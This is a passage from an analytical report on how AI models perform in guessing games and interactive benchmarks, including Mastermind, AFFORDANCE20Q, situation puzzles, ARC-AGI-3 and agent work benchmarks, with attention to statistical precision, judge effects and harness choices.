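Even in 2025, strong models had little room to improve on simple number games. In the four-digit game that Zou and colleagues adapted, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found more than 90% of the numbers. Testers can make such games harder by lengthening the code. In tests by Golde and colleagues, o3-mini's win rate fell to 29% with seven pegs and nine colours. But o3-mini dates from early 2025, so this result gives little evidence of the length at which a model from late 2026 would begin to fail.

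Longer codes are harder partly because a model can't list every possible code. If each digit and separator takes one token, listing the board game's 1,296 codes takes about 6,500 tokens, which a reasoning model can manage. Listing the 4.8 million codes with seven pegs and nine colours would take 38 million tokens, so the model has to reason about groups of codes instead.

Each reply in Mastermind also leaves more to work out when the code is longer. If all the pegs in a guess have different colours and the reply is one black and two white, there are 4 × 3 = 12 possibilities for which pegs the marks refer to when the code has four pegs, and 7 × 15 = 105 when it has seven.

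Longer codes are a much harder test only when the model can't run code. The short Mastermind program in the section on shortcuts compares about 1.7 million pairs of codes on its first turn. Checking all 4.8 million longer codes against one reply takes only about three times as many comparisons. The program couldn't search so many codes for the most informative guess, but it could always guess one that fits the replies so far.

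In ordinary Mastermind, counting guesses distinguishes strong models better than counting wins. Two models that win every game within 12 guesses have the same win rate, even if one averages 4.5 guesses and the other 4.8. Under Knuth's method, the number of guesses has a standard deviation of about 0.62. If the two models vary by about as much, the difference between their averages over 100 games each has a standard error of 0.09, so a gap of 0.3 is more than three standard errors.

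The average also has an exact floor, 4.340 guesses, so a tester can tell when there is nothing left to measure.

### AFFORDANCE20Q: who or what is losing?

In *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the hidden answer is an affordance, which is something that an object's physical form makes possible, such as piercing, storing liquid or letting light through. The guesser sees eight affordances and must pick the one that belongs to a hidden object. It may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface before making its single guess. The benchmark has 1,009 games with 454 objects.

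| Player | Correct | Turns in games won |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.5% | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.8% | 16.9 |
| The same 20 questions every time | 24.8% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3% | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9% | 18.5 |
| Program using the greedy rule | 51.2% | 4.6 |
| People | 64.2% | 10.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 15 models, ten points ahead of GPT-5. The models played so many games that each score has a standard error of only about 1.5 points, so this lead is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of games. The human score is less precise because it comes from five volunteers who played 30% of the games.

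Weak guessing, debatable answers and problems with the set-up all contribute to the low scores here. Identifying one of eight candidates takes only 3 bits of information, so a good player should need far fewer than 20 questions. The models asked useful questions for about five turns, but their later questions added almost nothing. In one game with a hidden knife, MiniMax-M2.5 had enough evidence for "pierce through" by the fifth turn and still guessed wrong.

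But the greedy program also failed in almost half its games. It scored each candidate affordance by how many of its ten typical objects still fitted the replies. It often chose the wrong affordance, probably because the hidden object wasn't typical.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues skipped the questions, told the models the name of the object and asked them to choose among the same eight affordances. The models were right between 54.6% and 75.6% of the time, so even the best one missed about a quarter of the answers. Some of those misses may come from errors in the answer key, since three people who labelled a sample of the pairs of objects and affordances agreed with it, by majority, 85.2% of the time.

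Much of GPT-5-mini's poor result is due to the referee, a language model that checks every question and rejects those that ask about an object's use or about two properties at once. Three rejections in a row end the game as a loss, which happened in 3.8% of GPT-5's games and 36.4% of GPT-5-mini's. Without those games, GPT-5-mini's score rises from 22.8% to 35.8%, close to GPT-5's 36.9%. By Jiang and colleagues' own figures, this moves GPT-5-mini from twelfth place to seventh, although they write that the ranking doesn't change.

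Each question also had a limit of 512 tokens. If hidden reasoning counted towards it, models such as GPT-5 could do very little reasoning, and their scores would be a poor measure of what they can normally do.

Wrong replies from the answerer are harder to assess. The answerer agreed with human judges on 93.4% of 300 questions. If the disagreements are independent, about 62% of 14-question games would contain at least one. Using GPT-5 as the answerer barely changed the scores, but GPT-5 agreed with the judges only 95.5% of the time, so the swap can't have removed much of the noise.

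The human volunteers did better than the models even though both played by the same rules and had to cope with the same answer key, which is the best evidence that the models guessed badly. The volunteers also had trouble around the tenth turn, when they tended to pick among two or three remaining candidates. Some said they couldn't think of a question to tell the candidates apart.

### Forty-six situation puzzles

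Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, tested models on 46 situation puzzles, in which the guesser has to explain a strange story. The guesser has 20 rounds, and in each it either asks a question or proposes an explanation. A wrong explanation uses up only that round. Another model, Grok-4.1-fast, is given the solution and replies "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant".

Gemini 3 Flash did best, solving 14 puzzles (30.4%). GPT-5-mini solved eight and Qwen3-max two. Three of the six models, including the top two, were small or fast versions, so 30.4% isn't the limit for the strongest models, even those of that period. The paper's charts shorten GPT-5-mini to "GPT-5", so readers could easily credit its result to the wrong model.

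With only 46 puzzles, each one counts for 2.2 points. Gemini leads GPT-5-mini by 13 points, but that is 1.5 standard errors, so Gemini may not be the better player. Its lead over Qwen3-max is about 3.5 standard errors.

None of the models solved any puzzles when they had to explain the stories without asking questions, so they evidently hadn't memorised the solutions and couldn't work them out from the stories alone. Raising the limit from five rounds to 20 helped some models. Gemini went from eight solved puzzles to 14 and DeepSeek-v3.2 from two to seven, while Kimi-k2 and Qwen3-max hardly improved. The extra rounds helped the stronger players most, which would be unexpected if the puzzles were merely noisy.

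The scores still depend on the judge, which has to decide whether an explanation is correct when the same story can be told in many ways. Yue and colleagues found that changing the judge shifted the models' scores but left their ranking mostly unchanged. Repeating the puzzles would show how much chance is involved. If Gemini solved the same 14 every time, the other 32 would be beyond its ability under these rules, but if it solved a different 14 each time, many of the results would depend on luck.

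### Do good players do well elsewhere?

Four models appear in the results for both SnorkelWordle and AFFORDANCE20Q.

| Model | SnorkelWordle | AFFORDANCE20Q |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 41.4% |

The OpenAI models lead in Wordle and the Google models lead in the other game. The rank correlation between the two games is −0.6, with or without the games that the referee ended. Four models are far too few to establish a general pattern, but noise can't explain the reversal. GPT-5 is 20 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Wordle and ten points behind in the other game, and each gap is at least four standard errors. Although the 512-token limit may have hurt GPT-5 more, neither game's scores would have predicted the other's.

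Yue and colleagues also tested their six models on other interactive tasks. In one, a model works on a hard mathematics problem and may ask the judge whether its intermediate steps are right. GPT-5-mini solved 73.1% of the problems, DeepSeek-v3.2 48.1% and Qwen3-max 46.2%, the same order as in the situation puzzles. In another, two models repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and Qwen3-max, the weakest at the puzzles, earned the most. Skill at asking a judge useful questions may carry over from situation puzzles to mathematics, but it seems to have little to do with skill at dealing with a partner.

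### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that come without instructions. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning as the four things the games test. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover the rules and the goal, which a Mastermind player gets in the prompt. Actions in ARC-AGI-3 also change the board, whereas guesses in Mastermind don't change the code.

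The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number that people needed on their first attempt. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the best verified score was 0.51% at the launch in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows how quickly that changed:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
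| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Six weeks after Claude Opus 5 scored 30%, the best result was much higher. The older scores in Twenty Questions may likewise be below what the strongest models can achieve.

Part of the jump came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with Standard harness scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

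| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The benchmark still separates the models with only one of the two harnesses, because it is saturated with the other. The leader also depends on the harness, since Claude Fable 5.2 is first in one column and third in the other.

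Keeping a model's reasoning mattered more than how much it produced. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The effect was similar for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it solved all six levels of one game when it kept its reasoning, whereas no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

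Losing its reasoning between turns harms a model's play less in Wordle than in a long game of Mastermind. In Wordle, the model can repeat its deductions from at most five guesses and their colours, which takes far less work than repeating those of a long Mastermind game. Testers of guessing games should therefore state whether models keep their reasoning between turns, just as they state the number of turns.

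Programs also help in ARC-AGI-3, as they do in Mastermind. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, compare its predictions with what happened, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games without this method and 95.35% with it. The higher figure is somewhat generous, because the model got a second attempt at a higher reasoning effort on games where it scored below 80, and the better result counted. These programs are harder to write than those for Mastermind, because the player first has to discover the rules, which a Mastermind prompt provides.

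High scores no longer require the largest models either. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) compressed an open 176-billion-parameter model to run on a single graphics card. The resulting system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, within nine hours and without internet access. It saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files to consult later.

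Faisal reports that the organisers plan to launch a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Designing new games takes people a lot of work. A Mastermind tester only has to change two numbers to get a larger game, but the larger game still tests the same few skills.

### Work with real tools

Snorkel AI's website also lists current benchmarks in which agents write software, operate a computer or build spreadsheets. The best models of late 2026 still score far below the maximum on these benchmarks.

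| Benchmark | Task | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Software engineering in a terminal | 65.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam V1.1 | Long professional assignments | 46.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 long tasks on a computer | 44.3%, Claude Opus 5 |
| SWE-bench CLI | Changes to several files of a program | 16.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| MBABench 2.0 | 101 financial models in spreadsheets | 15.8%, GPT-6 Astra |

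Epoch AI, a research institute, ran an even more direct test by giving six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models in the title, which lead the institute's general index of AI capabilities.

Unlike the guessing games, these tests involve actions with lasting effects, goals that need interpretation, and long chains of steps. But they lack the games' exact baseline. Nobody can calculate the best possible way to build a financial model, or how much a given step reduced the agent's uncertainty. When an agent fails, it may have misunderstood the request, overlooked a file or made an arithmetic mistake, and the final score doesn't show which.

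A benchmark may not be able to rank the strongest models even when they score well below its maximum. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, the top three are within 1.3 points of one another. On MBABench 2.0, the leader completed 16 tasks and the next entry completed eight, a gap of less than two standard errors if the tasks are independent.
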